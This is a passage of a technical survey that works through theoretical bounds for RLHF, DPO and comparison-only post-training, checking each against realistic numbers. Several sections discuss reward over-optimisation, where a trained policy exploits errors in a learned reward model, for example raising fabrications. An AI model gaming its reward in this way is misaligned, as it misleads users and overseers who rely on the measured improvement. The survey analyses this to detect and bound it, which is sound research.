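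This result is compatible with the square-root law, although they present it as disproving the law. The two coincide when rewards are Gaussian. The optimal policy then raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, which is exactly the maximum gain that the square-root law allows at that divergence. For other distributions, the exact formula is more informative.

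In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling came close to the theoretical limit. PPO fell well short, as did GRPO, a related method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The limit assumes that the reward used in training is also the reward that matters, so a method close to it is efficient but may still over-optimise.

They also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy, which makes it possible to predict the effect of training before doing any. The formula works even if one reward guides the training and another measures the result:

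$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r']-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r']=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r',\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

With human ratings as $r'$, this estimate could in principle reveal over-optimisation in advance, but it depends on responses that are rare under the reference policy. In the example with fabrications, a sample of 500 responses contains no fabrications 61% of the time, and the predicted change is then zero instead of a loss of 0.48.

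Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from an incorrect reward grows with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. They also prove that averaging $m$ reward models brings the result closer to the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$. The second result can hold only if the models' errors cancel out on average, but models trained on the same labels may make the same errors.

### How the limit depends on the amount of preference data

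Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

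$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Mroueh derived the limit from $K$. The limit from $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can at best pick the highest of roughly $2pM$ Gaussian values.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

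If each response suits only its own prompt, $p$ is 1/1,000 and 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would support 8.7 nats, but would raise the limit on the gain by only 17%. By this account, a developer should increase the permitted KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Assuming that rewards are independent is drastic, because a reward model could then learn nothing about one response from another. Real reward models are useful because they do generalise across responses, and $p$ captures this only crudely. So the formula is proved only for the simplified model. For real models it is an empirical regularity, which fits well but is not guaranteed to hold.

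### Faster rates under the KL penalty

Other results bound the number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. Without a KL penalty, the standard bound grows like $1/\epsilon^2$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with the penalty it grows like $1/\epsilon$, so halving the shortfall takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times.

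The penalty ensures that a small error in the estimated reward changes the policy only slightly. Without it, the best policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, and a tiny error can change which response that is. The penalised objective is almost flat near its maximum, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The mean squared error falls in proportion to one over the number of comparisons, and so does the expected loss.

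Earlier algorithms with this rate for comparison data lowered the estimated reward of poorly covered responses, a precaution known as pessimism. Wu and colleagues show that the plain estimate is enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta=1/\beta$, the sufficient number of comparisons is

$$\frac{6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C_{\max}\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

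Here $\mathcal R$ is a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest ratio of a response pair's probability under the reference policy to its frequency in the data.

The exponential makes this formula unusable at common settings. With $\eta=1$, the value in their simulations, and the best possible coverage, the formula requires about 12,000 comparisons for each unit of $\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$ to reach a shortfall of 0.01. With $\beta=0.05$ ($\eta=20$), it requires about $8\times10^{21}$.

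The exponential comes from a lemma that is also relevant to over-optimisation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. If the prompts have not changed and the labelled responses came from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient is therefore at most $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. This bound is 1.65 for $\beta=1$ but 22,000 for $\beta=0.05$, so only a strong penalty gives useful protection by itself.

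*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that data covering the optimal policy are both necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, obtain the fast $1/\epsilon$ rate with the two policies in the KL penalty swapped, and prove that the slower rate returns when the penalty is weak.

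All these guarantees concern the penalised objective. A large $\beta$ makes its optimum easy to find mainly by keeping it close to the reference policy, so a policy can be within 0.01 of the optimum and still give poor answers if the reference policy does.

### Reweighting the preference data

A developer can also try to reduce the reward-shift error by retraining the reward model for the responses that the policy now gives. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited labels on the SFT model's responses, ordinary training finds the best approximation for those responses, which is generally not the best one for the current policy's responses.

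Their remedy needs no new labels. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by an importance weight,

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

so that comparisons between responses typical of the current policy count for more. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no loss exceeds $B$, the reweighted reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

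$$4W\,\mathrm{Rad}+WB\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\mathrm{Rad}$ the Rademacher complexity of the reward models.

This shows that the method converges, but it gives no useful number for a large network. The Rademacher term has the weakness described earlier and is now also multiplied by $W$. If the policy has made both responses in some pair $e^5$ times as probable, $W$ is at least 22,000. With 100,000 comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining term alone is then about 250, while the loss cannot exceed 1.31.

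Large weights also make training unstable, so in their language-model experiments Ackermann and colleagues flatten them, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison with a weight of 22,000 then counts about 1% more than one with a weight of 1. They alternate between retraining the reward model and training the policy, each time updating the KL penalty's reference policy to the latest policy.

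On a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for PPO. In a separate test with one training run per method, PPO scored 59.6%, and moving the reference point without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain from two rounds therefore came from the new reference point. Because the weights were so flat, the experiments provide little evidence about how well true importance weighting would work.

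## Bounds based on how the training procedure behaves

The compression and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the result of training, while another family of bounds depends on how much that result changes when the training data changes. A training procedure has algorithmic stability if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's losses. The generalisation gap is then small, whatever else the architecture could express.

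### Why a stable algorithm generalises

Write $A(S)$ for the model that a training algorithm $A$ produces from the sample $S=\{z_1,\dots,z_n\}$. The algorithm is uniformly stable at level $\gamma$ if

$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)|\le\gamma$$

for every case $z$ and every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example.

The proof that stability limits the gap is short. Draw one extra case $z'$ from the same distribution, and let $S^i$ be the sample with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. All $n+1$ cases are i.i.d., so swapping the names of $z_i$ and $z'$ doesn't change any average. The average loss of $A(S)$ on its own training example $z_i$ therefore equals the average loss of $A(S^i)$ on $z'$. The population risk of $A(S)$ is its average loss on $z'$, which it has not seen. Hence

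$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z')-\ell(A(S^i),z')\big]\le\gamma.$$

This bound limits the average gap over samples and does not include the number of parameters. In 2020, Olivier Bousquet and colleagues proved a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It multiplies $\gamma$ by logarithms of $n$ and $1/\delta$ and adds a margin similar to Hoeffding's.

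Some algorithms are not stable at all. If we replace one of the nearest-neighbour rule's training examples, its loss on the old example can rise from 0 to 1, so $\gamma=1$. The same is true of a network that can memorise random labels, so Zhang and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against using uniform stability to explain generalisation. Post-training often stops long before the model has memorised its data, so it may be more stable.

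However, measuring stability doesn't help much. By the equation above, the average gap is the extra loss on an example when training leaves it out. To measure that, a developer must train without some cases and then test on them, which is an ordinary held-out test. Stability is useful when $\gamma$ can be derived mathematically.

Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer gave such an argument for stochastic gradient descent in 2016. They compare two runs on samples that differ in one example. The runs are identical until they reach that example, where the update can move their weights apart by at most $2\eta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the largest possible gradient. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough, later steps on shared examples cannot increase the distance. With one example per step and $p$ passes over the data, $\gamma$ is at most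 $2\eta L^2p$. For a single pass with $\eta=0.01$ and $L=1$, the bound is 0.02.

A transformer's loss is not convex, so even steps on shared examples can increase the distance between the two runs. If each step could increase it by 5%, 200 steps could multiply it by about 17,000. A stability bound for post-training therefore needs a reason other than convexity for the runs to stay close.

### A stability theorem for RLHF

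In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) derive a bound by making every training run move towards the same optimum. Earlier work mostly bounded the error of the learned reward, then assumed that the policy maximised that reward exactly. Li and colleagues analyse the trained policy directly, which they call an end-to-end approach. But they assume that the true reward of every response is known, so their theorem does not cover the reward-shift error described in the previous section.

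Each prompt and response has a fixed list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, whose length as a vector is at most $F$. The true reward is linear in them, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with $\theta^*$ of length at most $D$. The policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}.$$

The KL penalty has coefficient $\beta=1$, since any other value amounts to rescaling the reward. With $\theta=\theta^*$, this policy exactly optimises the RLHF objective, so it is the best policy for each prompt separately.

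Most of the theorem follows from that fact. Let $V_S(\theta)$ be the covariance of the features among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient of the training objective is then

$$V_S(\theta)(\theta^*-\theta),$$

which is zero at $\theta^*$ for every training set. The rewards contain no noise that the policy could overfit. Replacing a prompt can't move the optimum away from $\theta^*$, and can only change which features the training prompts give information about. If the responses to the training prompts never differ in some feature, training cannot learn how much that feature matters.

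With enough varied prompts, $\theta^*$ is the only point where the gradient is zero, and training to that point recovers the true reward exactly. For 4,096 features and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the theorem requires at least 210 trillion prompts.

### What feature coverage requires

Li and colleagues therefore replace this condition with a weaker one, feature coverage. For every prompt, every response and every training set, it must be possible to write

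$$\phi(x,y)=V_S\,b+\rho,\qquad\|\rho\|\le\epsilon_n,$$

where $V_S$ is evaluated at the trained policy, $b$ is some vector, and $\epsilon_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. In words, almost all of any response's features must lie in directions along which responses to the training prompts already vary.

Suppose two training sets differ in one prompt. The policy that is optimal for one of them then has a gradient of order $1/n$ on the other. By the gradient formula, the two optimal policies can differ only slightly in the covered directions, and by assumption the other directions hardly matter. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap of the trained policy is at most

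$$\left(\frac{\Gamma}{n}+6DF\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma}{n}}\right)\ln n\,\ln\frac1\delta+18DF\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where

$$\Gamma=\sup_{S,S'}\left\{12Dn\epsilon_n+\frac{24DF^3\,\sigma_{\max}(V_S)}{\sigma_{\min}^+(V_S)\,\sigma_{\min}^+(V_{S'})}\right\}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance and $\sigma_{\min}^+$ is the smallest positive one. If $\Gamma$ stays bounded, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, at a rate that does not depend on $d$.

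The constants in the bound are large. With rewards between $-1$ and 1 and the 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used for reinforcement learning, $\Gamma$ is at least 24, even with perfect coverage and the most favourable eigenvalues. The bound at 95% confidence is then about 5.3, although the rewards span a range of only 2. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 300 million prompts. Part of this looseness looks avoidable, because the proof bounds the KL divergence between two nearby policies by a multiple of the difference in their weights, whereas for small differences the divergence is proportional to the square of that difference. Using the square in the proof should leave mainly the last term of the bound, which is 0.18 in this example.

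The eigenvalues are a more serious problem. A language model gives every response some probability, so almost any training set technically covers every direction in which responses can vary. But if only one response in a billion varies in some direction, its eigenvalue is around $10^{-9}$, and $\Gamma$ can reach $10^{18}$. Rare, dangerous behaviour is likely to involve such directions.

A developer could partly test coverage by using a model's hidden states as features, estimating their covariance from sampled responses to the training prompts, and measuring how much of the features on other prompts lies outside the directions this covariance covers. A large remainder would refute the assumption, but the test could not confirm it, because the assumption covers every possible response and every possible training set, including one that repeats a single prompt $n$ times. The test also can't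 show that human judgement is linear in those features. Li and colleagues warn that applying their guarantee in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

### How many steps the theorem needs

Real training only approaches the optimum. After $T$ steps of gradient ascent, each using all the prompts, the policy's shortfall from the best policy is of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one random prompt per step, the shortfall is of order $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$. Both rates omit logarithmic factors.

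More steps make training more stable here, because every run ends near the same optimum, whereas in Hardt's result they make it less stable. But matching the $n^{-1/2}$ rate takes $n^2$ steps of gradient ascent or $n^4$ steps of the stochastic version. For 31,000 prompts, the stochastic version needs about $9\times10^{17}$ steps. With $T = 200$ steps, the number Zhu and colleagues used for their RLVR teacher, $T^{-1/8}$ is still 0.52.

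The guarantee also has the limitation that it applies to the intermediate policy with the smallest gradient over the full training set, not to the last policy. Finding that policy requires computing the full gradient at every step. The experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 features and involve no language model. In these simulations, the shortfall shrinks as $n$ and $T$ increase, as predicted.

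### Following each example's reward margin through DPO

In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) analyse training that stops early. They track the reward margin $m_j$ of each preference pair $j$, the quantity inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss. It equals $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one.

To get a tractable equation, they let each response be a single token and train only the model's last layer, a matrix $W$ that turns the hidden state $g(x)$ into logits. Let $u_j$ be a vector with $+1$ at the preferred token, $-1$ at the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The normalising constants cancel, so $m_j=\beta\,u_j^\top(W-W_0)g(x_j)$. Substituting the gradient of the DPO loss for the change in $W$ gives

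$$\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac{\eta\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma(-m_i)\,(u_i\cdot u_j)\,\big(g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\eta$ the learning rate.

Training on pair $i$ affects pair $j$ according to how similar their preferences and their hidden states are. Suppose the model is asked whether it would say a given statement, and should answer "yes" for "I prefer to play it safe" and "no" for "I enjoy taking large risks". The preferences are opposite, so $u_i\cdot u_j=-2$. If the hidden states also point in opposite directions, the product of the two similarities is positive, and learning either answer helps the model learn the other.

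The margin of a new prompt follows the same equation. If the prompt's hidden state resembles those of training prompts with the same preference, its margin rises along with theirs. The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ starts at 1/2 and stays at least 1/4 as long as no margin exceeds $\ln 3$. Im and Li analyse training only up to that point, which keeps the equation close to linear. By then, every training margin is between 0.027 and 1.10.

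### The data assumptions and the guarantee

The theorem concerns $K$ values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. Each value has two Gaussian clusters of hidden states, one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that oppose it, with $Q$ training examples in each. The clusters are centred at $b+c_i$ and $b-c_i$. The vectors $c_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another and to $b$, which all statements share and which has a length between 1/4 and 1/2. No two values may use the same pair of answers, so the theorem excludes a dataset in which every answer is "yes" or "no". At the stopping time, the error on new examples is at most

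$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

Im and Li calculate that, with ten values, more than 875 examples per cluster are needed for an error near zero. With 500, the bound is about 75, which is vacuous. Going from ten values to 100 raises the number of examples needed for an error below 5% only from about 880 to about 995, because that number grows with the logarithm of $K$. An earlier version of the theorem had $Q^{1/4}/6$ in the exponent instead of $Q/45$, and would have required more than 9 billion examples per cluster.

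But an unlucky training sample can make the error bound fail. The theorem shows only that the probability of failure is at most $8KQ^{9/4}e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the smaller of $Q^{3/4}/256$ and $c\sqrt Q/5$, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. With ten values and 880 examples per cluster, this limit is far above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Lowering the limit to 5% takes at least 184,000 examples per cluster, or 3.7 million in all, and more if $c$ is small.

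The clusters must also be extremely tight, with a standard deviation of at most $1/(32\sqrt Q)$ in each direction. The dimension can be at most $5Q$, so a typical example lies within about 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the two centres for a value are 2 apart. Almost any sensible method would separate such clusters. The permitted width shrinks as $Q$ grows, so for a fixed distribution the theorem stops applying once the sample is large enough.

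An error here means a margin of zero or less. A positive margin shows that training has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy, but the model may still give the rejected response a higher probability. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 0.027 means that the odds of the preferred response have risen by a factor of only 1.3. If the reference policy gave it odds of 1 to 100, the trained model will still nearly always choose the rejected response, yet this counts as a success under the theorem.

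Im and Li report that experiments with Llama-3.1-8B support their predictions. The hidden states for different personality traits shared a large component, and after Im and Li subtracted it, the states for different traits were close to perpendicular. They derive similar equations for responses of several tokens, but no guarantee. Their analysis also covers only test prompts from the training distribution.

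### Training on mislabelled preferences

The analysis above assumes that every label is correct. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) extends it to labels that are each flipped with probability $\epsilon$, and to IPO and SLiC, two methods related to DPO that apply different loss functions to the same margin. The paper also covers labels that are closer to random when the two responses are similar in quality.

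This version has one positive and one negative cluster, spread over a sphere. If the clusters are far enough apart and training stops early enough, the error on correctly labelled new cases is at most a constant times

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d\kappa^2}{5(2+\kappa)}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how concentrated the clusters are. The noise rate $\epsilon$ doesn't appear in this limit, which holds as long as $\epsilon$ stays below 1/2 by a margin of order $\frac{2+\kappa}{\kappa}\sqrt{\ln N/N}$. For 512 dimensions, the exponential is 0.06 at $\kappa=1/4$ and about $10^{-15}$ at $\kappa=1$.

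Random flips do so little damage because they mostly cancel. At the start of training, flipping a share $\epsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average gradient by $1-2\epsilon$ without changing its direction. The flips don't cancel exactly in a finite sample, and the remainder also affects the gradient, so the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. This means at least 4 times as many examples when 25% of the labels are flipped, and at least 100 times as many at 45%.

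Real labelling errors may not be random, though. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average noise rate if the rate varies between examples, but this can fail when the rate depends on the content. If a dataset has equal numbers of two kinds of statement, and labellers reverse 60% of the judgements on one kind and none on the other, the average noise rate is only 30%, but a model can learn the wrong answer for the first kind.

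Im and Li trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over statements from Anthropic's persona dataset. One set of statements was about wanting to remove safety precautions, and the other was about being willing to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that cannot communicate). The average hidden states for agreeing and disagreeing statements were 5.1 apart in the first set and 18.3 apart in the second. As predicted, it took more label noise to reduce accuracy on the second set. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated agreeing from disagreeing statements better than the base model in both sets, and was more robust to label noise.

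The same measurements show that real hidden states are far from meeting the assumptions of the DPO theorem. Their average length was 139.6, and their average cosine similarity to the centre of their own cluster was 0.956. Each centre is therefore about 133 from the origin, and a typical statement lies about 41 from its centre. If we rescale so that the two centres are 2 apart, as in the theorem, the shared component has a length of roughly 15 for the acausal-trade statements and 52 for the safety statements, but the theorem allows at most 0.5. The typical distance from the centre is 4.5 for the acausal-trade statements and 16 for the safety statements, but the theorem allows only about 0.07.

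### Late training as a random diffusion

The third approach describes the end of training statistically and feeds the result into a PAC-Bayes bound. Tang and colleagues suppose that the weights have settled near an optimum $\hat\theta$. Gradients pull them back towards it while random variation between batches knocks them about. In continuous time this is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which also describes a particle on a spring in a warm fluid:

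$$d\theta_t=-H(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\eta}\,\Sigma_g^{1/2}\,dW_t.$$

The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the loss at the optimum, $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of the gradient noise, and $W_t$ is Brownian motion. If the process runs long enough, the weights follow a Gaussian distribution around $\hat\theta$, and this distribution serves as the posterior.

The prior is a Gaussian centred on the starting weights $\theta_0$, with covariance $\Lambda$. Suppose also that $H$ and $\Sigma_g$ commute, which means that they share the same principal directions, and that the curvature in every direction is between $m>0$ and $M$. Corollary 2 then states that

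$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\tfrac12\Big[(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top\Lambda^{-1}(\hat\theta-\theta_0)+\tfrac{\eta}{2m}\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^{-1}\Sigma_g)-d+\ln\det\Lambda-\ln\det\Sigma_g-d\ln\tfrac{\eta}{2M}\Big].$$

The first term measures how far training has moved the weights, as in the earlier Gaussian bound. The trace and the determinants add up contributions from all $d$ directions in weight space, and the other two terms are multiples of $d$. Together, these remaining terms contribute, for each direction,

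$$\frac am-1-\ln\frac aM,$$

where $a$ is $\eta/2$ times the ratio of the gradient-noise variance to the prior variance. This expression is smallest at $a=m$, where it equals $\ln(M/m)$. So whatever covariance the prior has, and even if training has not moved the weights at all, the corollary's limit is at least

$$\frac d2\ln\frac Mm.$$

If the curvature varies only tenfold between directions, this is 4.6 billion nats for a model with 4 billion weights and 11.5 million nats for an adapter with 10 million weights. With 100,000 cases and a margin of 0.1, the limit is 2,000 nats, which is enough for about 1,700 weights. The 13-number adapter of Morris and colleagues would need only 15 nats, if the assumptions held for it.

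These bounds fail for an ordinary LoRA adapter. Doubling one of its thin matrices and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so without weight decay the curvature in that direction is zero. Then $m=0$ and the bound is infinite. In singular learning theory, by contrast, such redundancy makes the complexity term smaller.

The process also needs time to settle. Gradient descent is unstable unless the learning rate is below $2/M$, where $M$ is the greatest curvature, so in a direction with curvature $h$ the influence of the starting point takes at least about $M/(2h)$ steps to fade appreciably. After 200 steps, it can have faded that much only in directions with at least 1/400 of the greatest curvature. The approximation describes plain stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, whereas developers usually train with Adam and a changing learning rate. Tang and colleagues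 present the corollary as a local approximation on which their main theorems do not depend.

The corollary is useful mainly when the prompts used to compute the bound also influenced training. With fresh evaluation prompts, the prior can be the distribution of the trained weights itself, which makes the KL term zero.

### Comparing the three approaches

| Analysis | Main assumptions | Does it give a number for a particular model? | After a few hundred steps on a transformer |
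|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: stability of RLHF | Known linear reward, fixed features, feature coverage | No, because $\Gamma$ is a worst case over all training sets | Far too few steps, and the features change if training updates every layer |
| Im and Li: reward margins in DPO | Fixed features, one-token responses, tight perpendicular clusters | No, because the confidence level contains an unspecified constant | Short training fits the theory, but real clusters are much too wide |
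| Tang and colleagues: diffusion | Settled weights near an optimum with positive curvature in every direction | In principle, from measured curvature and gradient noise, but the number is vacuous for large models | The weights have not settled, and some directions are flat |

The reward-margin analysis comes closest to real post-training, because it doesn't require training to converge. Its prediction about label noise also held when Im and Li trained every layer, a case the theory only partly covers. They recommend measuring how well a model separates the two kinds of statement before training, to judge whether noisy labels are likely to be a problem. If the separation is poor, they suggest using a noise-resistant training method.

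## Bounds based on how much information the feedback carries

A training procedure can overfit only if its result depends on the sample. The stability bounds measure this dependence by how much the losses change when one example is replaced. Another approach is to count the bits of information the trained model retains about its sample.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved the standard bound of this kind, building on work by Daniel Russo and James Zou. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a model $h$ trained on a sample $S$ of $n$ cases,

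$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(h)-\hat R(h)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(S;h)}{2n}}.$$

Here $I(S;h)$ is the mutual information between the sample and the trained model, in nats. Training on a particular sample gives a distribution over models, and averaging over all samples gives another. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of the first from the second. It is zero if training ignores the sample, and at most $\ln M$ if training can only end at one of $M$ models.

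The mutual information is also the smallest expected KL term that any PAC-Bayes prior can give, because the ideal prior is the distribution of trained models averaged over all training samples. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives both PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds from the same inequality used to move from prior to posterior in Catoni's bound. For mutual information, the inequality limits the average gap to $I/t+t/(8n)$ for any $t>0$, and choosing the best $t$ gives the square-root bound $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$.

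Suppose a model retains one bit from every preference label, the most that a choice between two responses can carry. Then $I(S;h)=n\ln2$, the sample size cancels, and the bound on the average gap is $\sqrt{\ln2/2}\approx0.59$. More labels don't lower this bound, because the model retains another bit from each one. For the bound to be 0.1, the model could retain only about one bit for every 35 labels.

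Even 0.59 is too optimistic, because it counts the information in the labels but not in the prompts. If labellers always prefer a refusal for a set of dangerous requests, the labels carry no information. But a model could still memorise those prompts and refuse only them, making no errors in training and an error on nearly every new dangerous request. The 0.59 figure is correct only for new labels on the same prompts and responses.

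The bound also holds only on average over samples. Xu and Raginsky's version for 95% confidence multiplies the information by 20. If a model retains 100 nats of information about 100,000 cases, the average gap is at most 0.022, but the bound at 95% confidence is 0.20.

Two papers give tighter versions. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) uses the information a model retains about each example separately. If the labels are coin flips and a model stores only whether the number of "yes" labels is even, it retains one bit about the sample but nothing about any single example, and this version correctly gives a gap of zero. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) measures the information in a model's predictions instead of its weights. But all these quantities depend on what training would do with other samples, so a developer can't calculate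 them from one trained model.

### Building a procedure that retains less

A developer can instead design the procedure so that it cannot retain much information about the data. Xu and Raginsky discuss rounding the result to one of a finite list of models, adding noise to it, and penalising that information during training. Computing the exact penalty requires knowing the data distribution, so they replace it with the KL divergence from a fixed prior. The solution is again the Gibbs posterior, with its factor of $e^{-\omega n\hat R(h)}$.

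The stability argument from the previous section shows why this works. Replacing one example changes $\hat R$ by at most $1/n$, so it changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most $e^{2\omega}$. The average gap is therefore at most $e^{2\omega}-1$, or 0.105 for $\omega=0.05$. Learning is still possible with this $\omega$ because, with 100,000 examples, a model with an error one percentage point lower gets $e^{50}$ times the weight. However, sampling from this distribution over billions of parameters is impractical.

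### Post-training by comparisons alone

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit what the training algorithm can see. Their method, BBoxER, starts from a finished model and adjusts a small part of it by black-box search, which uses no gradients. One of the search algorithms, OneFifth, repeats three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the best adjustment so far.
2. Run both versions of the model on all the training examples and keep the one with the better score.
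3. If the new version won, double the size of the noise. If it lost, divide the size by $2^{1/4}$.

One win offsets four losses, so the noise settles at a size where about one new version in five wins.

The algorithm learns which version won, but not the scores or which examples made the difference. Once the random seed is fixed, the outcomes of the $b$ comparisons determine the final model. There are at most $2^b$ sequences of outcomes, so there are at most $2^b$ possible final models, and in principle someone could list them all before drawing the data. The union bound then gives a penalty of

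$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

however many weights the search adjusts. For 500 comparisons on 5,000 examples, the penalty at 95% confidence is 0.19. The mutual-information bound gives almost the same number, since 500 bits are 347 nats, but only as an average.

Random search would have a smaller penalty. If the developer generates 500 versions in advance and keeps the best, there are only 500 possible results and the penalty is 0.03. OneFifth has a larger penalty because each outcome affects what it tries next. A better prior can reduce it. If the developer assumes beforehand that each new version wins with probability 0.2, and 100 of the 500 do win, the penalty falls to 0.16.

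Labiad and colleagues use their bound to decide how many comparisons to allow. For 8,000 examples and a gap of 0.06, they get 189. But this calculation uses a confidence level of only 50% and assumes that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3, which fits a model that is right 90% of the time. For a model that is right 77% of the time, the same formula allows about 100 comparisons.

In the main experiment, they adjusted the normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside the network) of three models, using the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. That meant searching over 266,240 numbers for the Llama models and 149,504 for the Qwen model. The accuracies on GSM8K's test problems, averaged over five runs, were:

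| Model | Before | 150 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.3% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 80.0% | 82.9% | 83.6% |

At one bit per comparison and 95% confidence, the penalty is 8.5 percentage points for 150 comparisons and 11.9 for 300. The largest gain on the test problems is 3.6 points. So the bounds are non-vacuous, but they don't certify that any of these models improved unless accuracy rose much more on the training problems. The RLVR bounds of Zhu and colleagues, which used far more prompts, did certify an improvement.

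One bit per comparison may also be too low. These runs used D-CMA, an algorithm that usually proposes about 40 versions at a time and keeps up to half of them. Recording which ones it kept takes just under one bit per version. Current variants also weight the kept versions by rank, which raises the information recorded to about 2.4 bits per version and the penalty for 150 evaluations to about 13 points.

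The largest gain on GSM8K, 7.1 points over a base score of 56.9%, came from a single run that adjusted the attention layers with 300 comparisons. The run used three parallel searches and kept the best. Labiad and colleagues count $3\times2^{b/3}$ possible results for this design, which would mean a penalty of 7.0 points. That count assumes that the three searches split all $b$ comparisons, but by their description the searches split half of them and the winner continues with the other half. This gives $3\times2^{2b/3}$ possible results and a penalty of 9.8 points.

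Gains outside mathematics were small. After 1,200 comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B had improved by 0.9 points on each of two tests of science questions and common sense, and by 0.2 on a harder science test. Every comparison requires a pass over the whole training set, which took 30 to 40 seconds on 16 graphics processors for the Llama models.

Users who try both versions can also decide a comparison by vote, so the method could learn from human preferences without a reward model, but Labiad and colleagues tested it only on questions with known answers. They also bound the probability that an attacker who corrupts a few votes in each round changes the final model. With one corrupted vote per round, 150 rounds and 7,473 voters, the bound is 2.1, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

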